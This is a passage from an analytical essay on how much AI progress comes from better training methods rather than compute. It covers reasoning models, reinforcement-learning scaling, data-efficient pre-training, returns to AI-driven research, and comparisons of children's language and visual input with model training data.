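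The trained models were often more likely to succeed on the first attempt but solved fewer problems than the originals when both had 1,024 attempts. This suggests that training mainly made the models choose certain existing strategies more often. One of the exceptions was BoxNet, a puzzle that the original model rarely solved. Training on maths raised the success rate on it from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

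Greater reliability is a real gain for someone who needs one correct answer, even if the model already had the strategy before post-training. But in that case, some of the credit for the gain belongs to pre-training, which made the strategy available.

### How much reasoning models gained

OpenAI introduced o1, the first model trained in this way to reason at length, in September 2024. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much pre-training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match o1, using an S-shaped curve fitted to the training compute and test scores of earlier GPT models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, their estimate was about nine times the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor.

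Other pairs of OpenAI and Anthropic models gave gains between 1 and 100 on this test and two sets of maths problems, with a central estimate of about 10. Ho and Berg had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. They also ignored improvements in pre-training among the older GPT models. This makes extra compute look more useful than it was, so they could have underestimated the gain from reasoning.

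Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet makes it possible to separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking, because users can switch the long reasoning off. Each accounted for roughly half of the gain; since gains multiply, a tenfold total would consist of two factors of about 3. The gain from training saves training compute, although even without extended thinking the new model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Extended thinking increases the number of tokens per answer by a further 10 to 20 times. A user who asks millions of questions could easily spend more on the extra tokens than a larger training run would have cost. This helps explain why Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best models on benchmarks was becoming more expensive while the price of reaching any fixed score fell.

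In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes lists reinforcement learning and long reasoning among the important changes that researchers can't really quantify as efficiency. He has a point when the gain is large, since even Ho and Berg note that there may not be enough text in the world for a pre-training run that would match a strong reasoning model. But his rate of 30% a year leaves such changes out, so it is a poor guide to how quickly the best models improved after 2024.

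The gains were also uneven. Reasoning models did better on about 90% of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs, but they improved little at creative writing or at guessing where a photo was taken. Most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, so they favour the skills that reinforcement learning can train most directly. Cheng and colleagues also found uneven gains when they trained models from Alibaba and Google on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both models improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse.

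### How the training recipe changes the curve

Khatri and colleagues wanted to know how reinforcement learning responds to more compute, and whether a better recipe changes that response. They used over 400,000 hours on Nvidia chips, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on maths, and tested it on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection. The pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

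R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling that the recipe approaches with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The model reaches 90% of its total gain at three times M if B is 2, and at nine times M if B is 1.

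Some changes mainly made training faster. Generating new solutions while the model was still learning from earlier ones left the ceiling almost unchanged but reached it much sooner, because fewer chips sat idle. This saves chip-hours but doesn't reduce the number of arithmetic operations. Other changes raised the ceiling. For example, calculating the model's final probabilities more precisely raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61.

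When a newer recipe has a higher ceiling, its compute-equivalent gain can't be stated as a single number because it depends on the target pass rate. The older recipe needs some finite multiple of the newer one's compute to reach 0.50. If the fitted curve is right, the older recipe can't reach 0.55 with any amount of compute, so the gain at that target is infinite.

The effects also depended on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices and then removed them one at a time, most removals hardly changed the ceiling. Even removing the extra precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Gundlach's team found a similar overlap between the effects of changes to the Transformer.

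The curves predicted longer runs well. A fit to the first 50,000 chip-hours of the largest run closely matched the result at 100,000, though this was only a doubling. The formula also holds the model and the problems fixed, and both matter a great deal. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that the way reinforcement learning scales depends on how the starting model interacts with the set of problems. Better post-training also didn't make a stronger starting model any less useful. In Khatri and colleagues' work, a larger mixture-of-experts model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model using one-sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute.

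### GPT-5 and the budgets behind it

GPT-5 is the best-known case in which a developer seems to have built a better model with less compute. Each earlier generation of GPT used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Had GPT-5 followed that trend, its pre-training would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the news publication Transformer. Instead, it probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier, and still did better at coding, search and many other tasks. OpenAI hasn't published compute figures for either model.

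Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates how OpenAI's shift to post-training could have saved so much compute. Until late 2024, developers typically used 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training, for example $200 million worth compared with $2 million. With the new reasoning techniques, a model might reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. The dollar amounts are illustrative, and the tenfold saving is a rough estimate from benchmarks, similar to Ho and Berg's, so the example is not a second measurement of the gain.

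GPT-4.5 might have been easy to beat because something went wrong in its training. Mertens and colleagues found that it scored as though OpenAI had used 44 times less compute than the estimate they used. But a newsletter post, *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, uses Meta's eight Llama 3 models to estimate how much a model should improve with ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, and finds that GPT-4.5 improved at least that much. If so, larger pre-training runs still worked as expected, and post-training was a cheaper way to improve performance on the tasks that OpenAI cared about.

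GPT-5 was part of a longer pattern. Epoch AI estimates that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of at most 1.55-fold a year. If methods improved threefold a year in that period, they accounted for at least 71% of the growth in effective compute. The claim that better methods contributed more than computing power therefore looks fairly strong for this period, provided we count only the final training runs of the best models.

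Capabilities have improved faster since April 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks in a single score, rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. GPT-5 scored 150 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and Epoch AI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, which is again a rise of about 15 points a year.

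Epoch AI links the faster rise to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, but the estimated turning point came about five months before o1. Its *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a similar acceleration in three of four measures, mostly of programming and maths. The fourth, WeirdML V2, gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and showed no acceleration. It has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. Still, we would expect this pattern if much of the faster progress came from training on problems whose answers can be checked.

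We can't tell from the rise in the index whether methods replaced spending, because developers were spending more outside the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or answering users. Developers used that compute to find and test better methods, so the 71% above counts some progress that larger budgets paid for as progress from methods.

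Some of the gain also came from starting with a very small post-training budget. If a developer spends $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, a tenfold increase in post-training spending adds $18 million. The next tenfold increase adds $180 million. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, so a developer at that rate would go through both increases in eight months. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* therefore expects the growth of reasoning training to slow to that of training compute as a whole, about fourfold a year. After that, developers would need better training methods or much larger budgets to keep improving models at the same pace.

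Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to an estimate by Josh You listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These totals don't show how much went to reinforcement learning, and Ho wrote in February 2026 that there was too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend.

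## How much room is left for better methods

When people say that better methods have plenty of room left, they may mean that far more efficient methods are possible, that researchers will find them, or that researchers can find them without more computing power. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others. The brain, for example, may prove that very efficient learning is possible, but it doesn't show how soon anyone will match it.

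Experiments on language models give more direct evidence that gains are possible. In several recent experiments, researchers trained better models on the same text, though usually by using more compute.

### Getting more from the same text

Kim and colleagues, in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, limited their training data to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on compute, because the supply of web text grows by only about 3% a year. The standard way to spend extra compute on a small dataset is to repeat the text and enlarge the model. Beyond a certain point this causes overfitting, where the model learns quirks of its training text that don't hold elsewhere and its loss on new text rises. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

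Stronger weight decay fixed this. Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at each training step, so only patterns that the text keeps reinforcing leave a large mark. Developers usually set its strength to 0.1, but for the largest models in the experiment the best value was 3.2. Bigger models then did better at every size tested, and their loss followed the formula

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The best loss with the standard method was 3.75.

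The researchers also built ensembles by training several models on the same text, each with different random starting parameters and a different document order, and averaging the models' raw scores for each possible next token. Each model probably picks up somewhat different patterns, so the average can use more of them than any single model. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a loss below 3.43, which a single model could reach only at infinite size.

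Kim and colleagues express these gains as the factor by which the standard method would need more text to reach the same loss.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Saving in text | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 1.4 billion parameters, strong weight decay | 2.09-fold | Trained |
| One model of unlimited size, strong weight decay | 2.29-fold | Extrapolated |
| Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75-fold | Trained |
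| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 5.17-fold | Extrapolated |

The best-known figure, 5.17, is therefore a limit that nobody can reach, while 3.75 comes from models that exist. The savings were similar with up to 1.6 billion training tokens, and the fitted curves suggest they would persist with more. But the largest models train on thousands of times as much text, so applying the result to them is a long extrapolation.

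These methods use more compute to make do with less text. The single model with 1.4 billion parameters read the text eight times, which took about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model with 330 million parameters on 6.7 billion tokens, which is 33 times as much text. A developer who had that much text would do far better to use it. Distillation can at least reduce the compute needed to run the result. A single model with 300 million parameters, trained partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight, kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

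The largest saving in data was in mathematics, where Kim and colleagues gave an existing Meta model with 3 billion parameters further training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three maths benchmarks, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The researchers call this a 17.5-fold saving in data. However, the comparison favours the ensemble. About half of its improvement over ordinary training on 4 billion tokens came from smaller batches and repeated text, whereas the model trained on 73 billion tokens used the original settings and might also have scored higher with better ones.

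Extra compute can also go into writing new text. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) noted that ordinary pre-training treats every document separately, although a research paper and the code that implements it have a lot in common. They used a small model to find pairs of similar documents in the training text. They then trained a model already pre-trained on that text to write the second document of each pair when given the first, and used it to write new documents related to the real ones. Given a forum post about coffeehouses in San Diego, for instance, it wrote an essay on espresso machines. Finally, they trained a fresh model on a mixture of the real and new documents.

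To measure the benefit, Yang and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each. A model that read the same 10 billion tokens 20 times averaged 47.7% on six question-answering tests. Compared with that model, one trained on 200 billion different tokens scored 5.5 points higher. One trained on the 10 billion real tokens and 75 billion synthetic ones scored 2.3 points higher, or 42% of the gain from having 20 times as much text. In a run five times as long, the share was 48%.

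These percentages make the gains look larger than they are, because test scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the amount of data. Getting 42% of the gain from 20 times as much text is equivalent to having about 20^0.42, or 3.5, times as much text. In the longer training run, the synthetic text also brought only a sixth of the possible improvement in perplexity on ordinary web pages, and 8.7% of the synthetic documents contained factual errors, compared with 1.8% of the real ones.

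Yang and colleagues' "compute-matched" comparison equalizes only the number of tokens read in the final training runs. It leaves out the compute needed to pre-train a first model, do extra training on the pairs of documents and generate all the synthetic text. If the first model takes as much compute as the final one, the total more than doubles. Like the ensembles, this method reduces the need for text by using more compute.

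Training a model on patterns with no language in them before training it on text seems to save compute. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change state at each step according to the states of their neighbours, as in Conway's Game of Life, the best-known example. In these experiments, a small neural network with random parameters set the rule, and each sequence had a new rule. The researchers turned each two-by-two block of cells into a token and had a language model predict how the grid would develop.

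Because the rule is always new, the model can predict well only by working out the rule from the earlier part of the sequence. This is a form of in-context learning, adapting to information in the input without changing the parameters. The researchers left out sequences that were too simple, judging simplicity by how much a standard compression program could shrink them. They then kept all the model's parameters except those of its input and output layers, and continued training on ordinary text.

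Models with up to 3 billion parameters that trained first on 164 million tokens of synthetic patterns and then on text reached the final loss of a text-only model 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, even counting the synthetic tokens. At the same compute per token, this saves 23% to 38% of the training compute, and the patterns take little compute to generate. Using 1.6 billion tokens of real text in the first stage helped less. On one collection of educational web pages, the speedup rose from 1.3 to 1.6 times when the model grew from 1.6 to 3 billion parameters.

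A gain of 1.6 is as large as the gains Gundlach and colleagues measured from most single changes to the Transformer. But the result comes from one group and from fairly small models, and the gains on reasoning tests were uneven. With 32 attempts per problem, the success rate on school maths problems rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%. On one programming test, Lee and colleagues found no significant improvement on the first attempt.

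These experiments make it unlikely that standard pre-training is close to the best possible method. Yang and colleagues trace their gain to a known weakness of the Transformer, which often can't infer that "B is A" after training on "A is B". They think a better design might learn the relations between documents without any synthetic text. That would save the compute their method now uses, but nobody has built such a design. Apart from the maths test, the measured gains are between 1.3-fold and fourfold, which is useful but doesn't show that methods hundreds of times more efficient exist.

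### Limits on faster code

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes distinguishes better learning algorithms from optimizations, which make a given training run faster on particular chips. Optimizations have calculable limits, because a chip can't exceed its maximum rate of arithmetic and a program can't store a number in less than one bit. Byrnes guesses that optimization could make a hasty first version of a program about 20 times faster. Many months later, after the easy improvements, a further threefold speedup might still be possible.

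Suppose a developer's chips reach 40% of their maximum speed and work with 16-bit numbers. Running them at full speed would make computation 2.5 times faster. If speed doubled every time the number of bits halved, one-bit numbers would make it another 16 times faster, for a total of 40 times. That estimate is generous, since one-bit numbers would probably make the model worse. Even so, gains of threefold a year would use up the whole improvement in less than three and a half years.

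Progress of this kind also tends not to show up in the statistics. When a company buys more chips, the chips often spend more time waiting for one another, and engineers have to work hard just to get back to the old 40%. From outside, the company appears to have more compute and the same methods. The compute-equivalent gain also leaves out most of this work, because it counts arithmetic operations.

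Nobody knows of a comparable ceiling for learning algorithms. Text is never fully predictable, so the loss can only go so low, but we can't infer from that limit how little compute a model needs to reach a given loss. Byrnes describes two opposing views. One is that people quickly get close to the best their data and hardware allow, unless they switch to an entirely different approach. The other is that a great many improvements remain, which would take thousands of person-years to find and together make training orders of magnitude more efficient. He favors the first view and thinks the history of language models supports it, though only weakly. Much of that support depends on his own low estimate of progress since 2018. It also depends on what counts as a different approach, since the Transformer could be one.

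Anthropic gives its AI models a piece of training code and measures how much faster they can make it run. It reports that the speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026.

Since the starting code stayed the same, this is good evidence that the models became better at the task. It doesn't mean that training in general became 52 times faster, because engineers at AI companies don't start from that code. If the improved version does the same arithmetic on the same machine, the original used at most 1/52 of the machine's capacity, or about 2%. Code that already uses 40% can't get more than 2.5 times faster in this way. A model can go further by changing the algorithm so that it needs less arithmetic, but a single speed-up figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from each kind of change. And one task can't show whether the models have become equally good at finding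 new learning methods.

Even a very large gain in one part of a system may do little for the whole. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers a process with two necessary parts whose compute requirements add up. If each part needs 50 units and AI cuts one requirement by a factor of 100, the total falls from 100 to 50.5, slightly less than a twofold gain. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up while the easier part improves, then stalls until someone improves the other.

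### Whether research can speed itself up

How quickly people find better methods depends on the returns to research, which economists measure with a number r. Each doubling of the total research effort since a field began multiplies efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r = 1 and quadruples if r = 2. If r is small, ideas quickly get harder to find, and the field needs more and more researchers to keep improving at the same rate.

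The value of r becomes especially important if AI models do the research themselves. In the simplest model, the number of chips is fixed, and better methods let those chips do proportionally more research. Each doubling of total effort takes twice as much work as the last, but the AI researchers now work 2^r times as fast. The time a doubling takes therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1−r) at each step. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take:

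| Returns to research (r) | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |

With r = 1.5, the first four doublings take about two and a half years and make methods 64 times as efficient. With r = 0.5, they take more than seven years and make methods only 4 times as efficient. When r is above 1, the model predicts that progress keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it, which people call a software intelligence explosion.

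Anson Ho reports in an article for Epoch AI that published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, both on a logarithmic scale, gives a rough value. If research effort triples each year, r is 1 when efficiency also triples. It is ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1, when efficiency rises tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess. It is about 0.24 when efficiency rises 30% a year, which is Byrnes's figure, although that figure leaves out data and post-training. The disagreement about the speed of past progress therefore leads to opposite forecasts.

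All of these calculations attribute every gain in efficiency to research. If the Transformer's advantage grew partly because training runs grew, more research alone would not have produced the same gain, and the true r is lower. Ho considers this a serious flaw in nearly all existing models of an explosion. His estimate of faster progress raises r, but after reviewing the evidence he thought an explosion was less likely than he had before.

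Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how much research better AI models add, which the simple model only assumes. They ask under what conditions capabilities would keep accelerating even if outside inputs such as human labor and training compute stopped growing. They assume that research effort and the efficiency of methods have both tripled each year. Based on their estimate of how much extra compute improves capabilities, a threefold gain in efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the process to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to triple research effort in turn, so each point would have to raise it by roughly 15%.

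The evidence available to Cunningham and colleagues suggests that each point a model gains raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. When the older model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to pass the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress has not yet reached that threshold, but that the feedback is getting stronger.

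The result is sensitive to the assumed rate of progress. If methods improve tenfold a year, the same conversion makes them worth 15 points a year, and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the observed 9%. However, 15 points is about the whole yearly rise of the index, which would leave no gains to attribute to growth in compute. So if research effort triples each year, the threshold can't plausibly be much lower than 7%.

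The 9% is more likely too high than too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and in a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain over 16 points would be about 4% per point. Engineers' work is also only one part of research, so doubling their productivity doesn't double research output.

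Still, an average over more than a year can hide a recent increase. AI models that can barely write code add almost nothing to research, but once they program well, further improvement may add a lot. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that researchers now find the models much more useful. Research effort may therefore now be growing faster than threefold a year, in which case the old estimate of the returns no longer holds.

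### Whether ideas need large tests

Researchers also need chips to find out which ideas work. Ho reports that Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, said many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Conversely, reinforcement learning for reasoning and training on human feedback would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, but became important with much larger ones.

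Yang and colleagues write that their method can't be scaled down, because a model that is too small may write incoherent text, and training on that text wouldn't test the idea. A researcher with only a few chips could have had the idea but couldn't have found out that it worked.

If experiments are the bottleneck, more or better AI researchers will help less than the simple model predicts. Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and programming and the other half waiting for experiments. AI that did all the thinking and programming instantly would only double the pace. OpenAI's heavy spending on experiments suggests they are valuable, but it doesn't show how well clever researchers could manage with fewer.

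Economists would ask how easily a company can replace experiments with thought. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labor and compute, but their results were inconclusive. The best test would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labor and compute, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

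The bottleneck is probably not absolute. Small experiments are often informative, as they were when Li and colleagues compared ways of choosing training data. The benefit of training on cellular automata also appeared at every model size tested, from 400 million to 3 billion parameters. If researchers could predict more reliably which small results will hold in large runs, they would need fewer large tests.

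Better methods also let researchers run more experiments with the same compute. If a new method reaches a given capability with a third of the compute, researchers can run three times as many tests at that level. This doesn't help if the next important methods only work in models larger than a company can afford to train repeatedly.

Better data may depend less on scale than new architectures do. Ho suggests that AI might speed up its own progress just by building better reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks with programs that check the answers. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI could help design these environments, but they think better filtering of pre-training text is probably a one-time gain. Models may need to reach a certain size before they can learn from harder tasks, so improving environments may also require more compute.

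There may also be methods that bring large gains at every scale, or that get much more from the largest training runs developers can already afford. Ho doubts they are easy to find, because researchers would probably have found them already if they were. That argument is weaker if AI systems that do research become much more capable than human researchers. He thinks compute will be a strong bottleneck but still gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within one year.

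### AI models as researchers

AI models already do some kinds of research well. In tests that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but failed most of the complex debugging problems. Anthropic also compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

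These results come mostly from the companies that sell the models. Choosing well between research options is also easier than running a research programme. One independent study found that people rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, while another found that models were weak both at judging what to pursue and at carrying it out. Cunningham and colleagues note that automated optimization often reaches diminishing returns quickly.

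They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, for example in making finished models run faster, and least with new architectures, which take many resources to test. If so, AI will speed up research most in the areas with the least room for improvement. Gains could then be rapid for a while, but the larger possible gains in learning efficiency would come more slowly. The two kinds of research aren't fully separate, though. An AI system used only to raise a benchmark score might find an algorithm that learns from much less data, and researchers could then use it for everything else.

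## How much people and models take in while learning

The most familiar argument that much better learning methods must exist compares word counts. By about age 12 a child has heard fewer than 100 million words, while recent language models train on tens of trillions of tokens. The usual objection is that children also see, hear and touch the world, so they may take in more data than any model. The word counts are fairly reliable, but estimates of sensory data differ by a factor of up to a billion, depending on where in the nervous system researchers measure.

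### Words

The usual figure for how many words children hear comes from Gilkerson and colleagues (2017), who asked 329 families near Denver to put a small recorder in their child's clothing for one day a month. Software estimated how many words adults had spoken near the child, including words meant for someone else. The children were 2 to 48 months old, and at most ages the average was between 12,000 and 14,000 words in 12 hours. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses 13,000 a day, which comes to 19 million words in the first four years. At the same rate, a child would hear 57 million by age 12.

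Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) used the same study to set the word limit for a contest in training language models on about as much language as a child gets (*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*). They assumed that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12, and rounded up to 100 million. The rounding leaves some room for what the recordings miss, such as other children's speech, television and reading.

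The amount of speech children hear varies widely between homes. In *Growing Up in a Digital World*, recordings of 84 two-year-olds ranged from about 4,000 to 34,000 adult words a day. Over 12 years, those rates would add up to about 18 million and 150 million words. The range over childhood is probably narrower, because quiet and talkative days average out. In the Denver study, counts from the same family a month apart had a correlation of only about 0.4.

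In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. Over a 16-hour day, that rate is about two and a half times the Denver average, but his figure includes reading.

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) estimated upper and lower bounds on how much language people take in. A child surrounded by talk hears about a million words a month, and a child in a home with little speech hears about 100,000. For an upper bound on a literate 20-year-old, he added two or three books a week for 10 to 15 years. He concluded that language models receive four or five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more language than children, and at least three orders of magnitude more than the most literate adults.

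Training sets have grown a lot since Frank's comparison. Chinchilla, which he included, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Alibaba's Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion in 2025. The table converts both figures to words at three quarters of a word per token, which is only a rough rule for a training set with many languages and computer code.

| Learner | Words taken in | Chinchilla took in | Qwen3 took in |
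|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 175,000 times as many | 4.5 million times as many |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot of speech | 60 million | 17,500 times | 450,000 times |
| Twelve-year-old, rounded up | 100 million | 10,500 times | 270,000 times |
| Young adult, Patel's estimate | 200 million | 5,300 times | 135,000 times |
| Literate 20-year-old, upper bound | 400 million | 2,600 times | 68,000 times |

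The gap therefore grew about 26-fold between the two models. Patel describes the gap as "close to a million fold". A gap that large would require a training set of about 200 trillion tokens, which is at the high end of what he assumes for the leading models.

Developers use more text because it still improves their models and is cheap compared with the chips, so a widening gap between how much text models and people take in doesn't mean that models are getting worse at learning from it.

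The abilities being compared also differ. A model trained on trillions of words can answer questions about law and medicine in many languages, which no five-year-old can do. Frank notes that researchers usually give children simple tasks with a lot of help, while they test models on complex reasoning. He expects a gap to remain under fairer tests, because adults pass most of the tests given to models despite having experienced far less language than models have.

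### Children get more from each word as they grow

Dividing one total by another also treats every word as equally useful. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, found that children learn much more from each word as they get older. He used repeated vocabulary checklists from parents of 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old, who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word depend on the child's age t:

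odds = constant × t^κ

The estimates of κ were between 10.6 and 13.3. Even at 10.6, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,550. If every word a child heard added the same amount of evidence, κ would be 1, and the odds would only double. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

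Frank also trained small GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. The models' κ was about 1, whether he followed one model through training or trained separate models on increasingly large samples. Children's learning may speed up because their memory and processing improve, or because they use words they know to work out new ones.

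The checklists record what children say, so some of the acceleration may come from better control of speech. The models were also much smaller than modern ones, which can learn a new word from one example in a prompt. But this in-context learning usually appears only after training on far more words than a child hears, so it doesn't remove the difference in early learning.

### LeCun's count of what a child sees

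Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, argues that text carries too little information to teach a learner how the world works. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out his calculation. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years. Each eye sends signals to the brain along an optic nerve with about a million fibres, and LeCun assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second. The total is

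16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 bytes

A language model trained on 10^13 tokens, at two bytes per token, takes in 2 × 10^13 bytes. LeCun concluded that a child had seen about 50 times as much data.

The figure of 10 bytes, or 80 bits, per fibre is much too high. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) recorded from the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve in guinea pigs. They showed each retina the same short films of natural scenes 60 to 100 times, counted any variation in a cell's response to the same film as noise, and subtracted it. This left 6 to 13 bits a second per cell, depending on the type of cell. Even without noise, the cells could have carried only about 20 to 40 bits a second each at their firing rates. For a human retina with about a million such cells, they estimated a total close to the speed of an early Ethernet connection,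 about 10 million bits a second.

LeCun seems to have lowered his estimate of a child's visual input. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he now puts both a four-year-old's visual input and all the text on the internet at about 10^14 bytes. The new visual estimate implies roughly one byte per fibre per second, close to the measured rate. The new comparison also removes the child's 50-fold lead, although all the text on the internet is more than one model's training set.

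A recalculation from 2026 extends the comparison to age 12 and uses 10 bits a second per fibre. It counts the second eye as adding only 20%, because both eyes see mostly the same scene. For the model, it uses a more recent training set of 40 trillion tokens.

| | LeCun's assumptions, extended to age 12 | 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|
| Optic-nerve fibres | 2 million | 1 million, plus 20% |
| Bits per second per fibre | 80 | 10 |
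| Waking seconds | 1.73 × 10^8 | 2 × 10^8 |
| Visual data, in bits | 2.8 × 10^16 | 2.4 × 10^15 |
| Training tokens | 10^13 | 4 × 10^13 |
| Bits per token | 16 | 16 stored, or 4 compressed |
| Text data, in bits | 1.6 × 10^14 | 6.4 × 10^14, or 1.6 × 10^14 |
| Visual data divided by text data | about 170 | about 4, or 15 |

The correction gives two ratios because there are two ways to measure the information in text. Storing a token takes about 16 bits, but because text is predictable, a good compression program needs only about one bit per character, or four per token. A language model's loss also measures how predictable text is. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97 is equivalent to 2.8 bits per token, which would raise the ratio to about 21.

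Neither ratio compares equivalent quantities. The visual figure leaves out noise but is still too high, because neighbouring cells respond to overlapping parts of the scene and Koch and colleagues treated them as independent, which counts the same information several times. The rate per cell is also uncertain. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* lists measurements from about 2 to 21 bits a second in rabbits and guinea pigs, depending on the type of cell and what the retina was shown. At 2 bits a second, the child sees slightly less data than the stored text contains, while at 21 the child sees about 30 times as much as the compressed text contains.

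### Where to measure

Estimates of how much visual information people take in depend on where it is measured. *The restless brain* reports that about 10^10 bits a second reach the retina, 10^6 leave it through the optic nerve, and 10^4 arrive at the layer of the visual cortex that receives most of the input from the eyes. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* reports Zheng and Meister's estimate that the light-sensitive cones in one eye produce about 1.6 × 10^9 bits a second. They also estimate that people type, read or solve a Rubik's cube at only about 10 bits a second.

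The next table multiplies each rate by the same 200 million waking seconds and compares the result with 40 trillion tokens of compressed text.

| Where the count is made | Bits per second | Total by age 12, compared with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Light reaching the retina | 10^10 | 12,500 times as much |
| Output of the cones in one eye | 1.6 × 10^9 | 2,000 times as much |
| Optic nerve, from Koch and colleagues' rate | 1.2 × 10^7 | 15 times as much |
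| Optic nerve, in *The restless brain* | 10^6 | slightly more |
| Arrival in the visual cortex | 10^4 | one eightieth |
| Human behaviour | 10 | one eighty-thousandth |

The optic nerve is the most natural place to make this comparison, since the brain can learn only from what the eye sends it. The last row measures what people do, so it may miss things they learn from without acting on them at the time. But the two figures for the optic nerve differ about tenfold, so whether a child takes in far more than a model or roughly the same amount depends on which figure is used.

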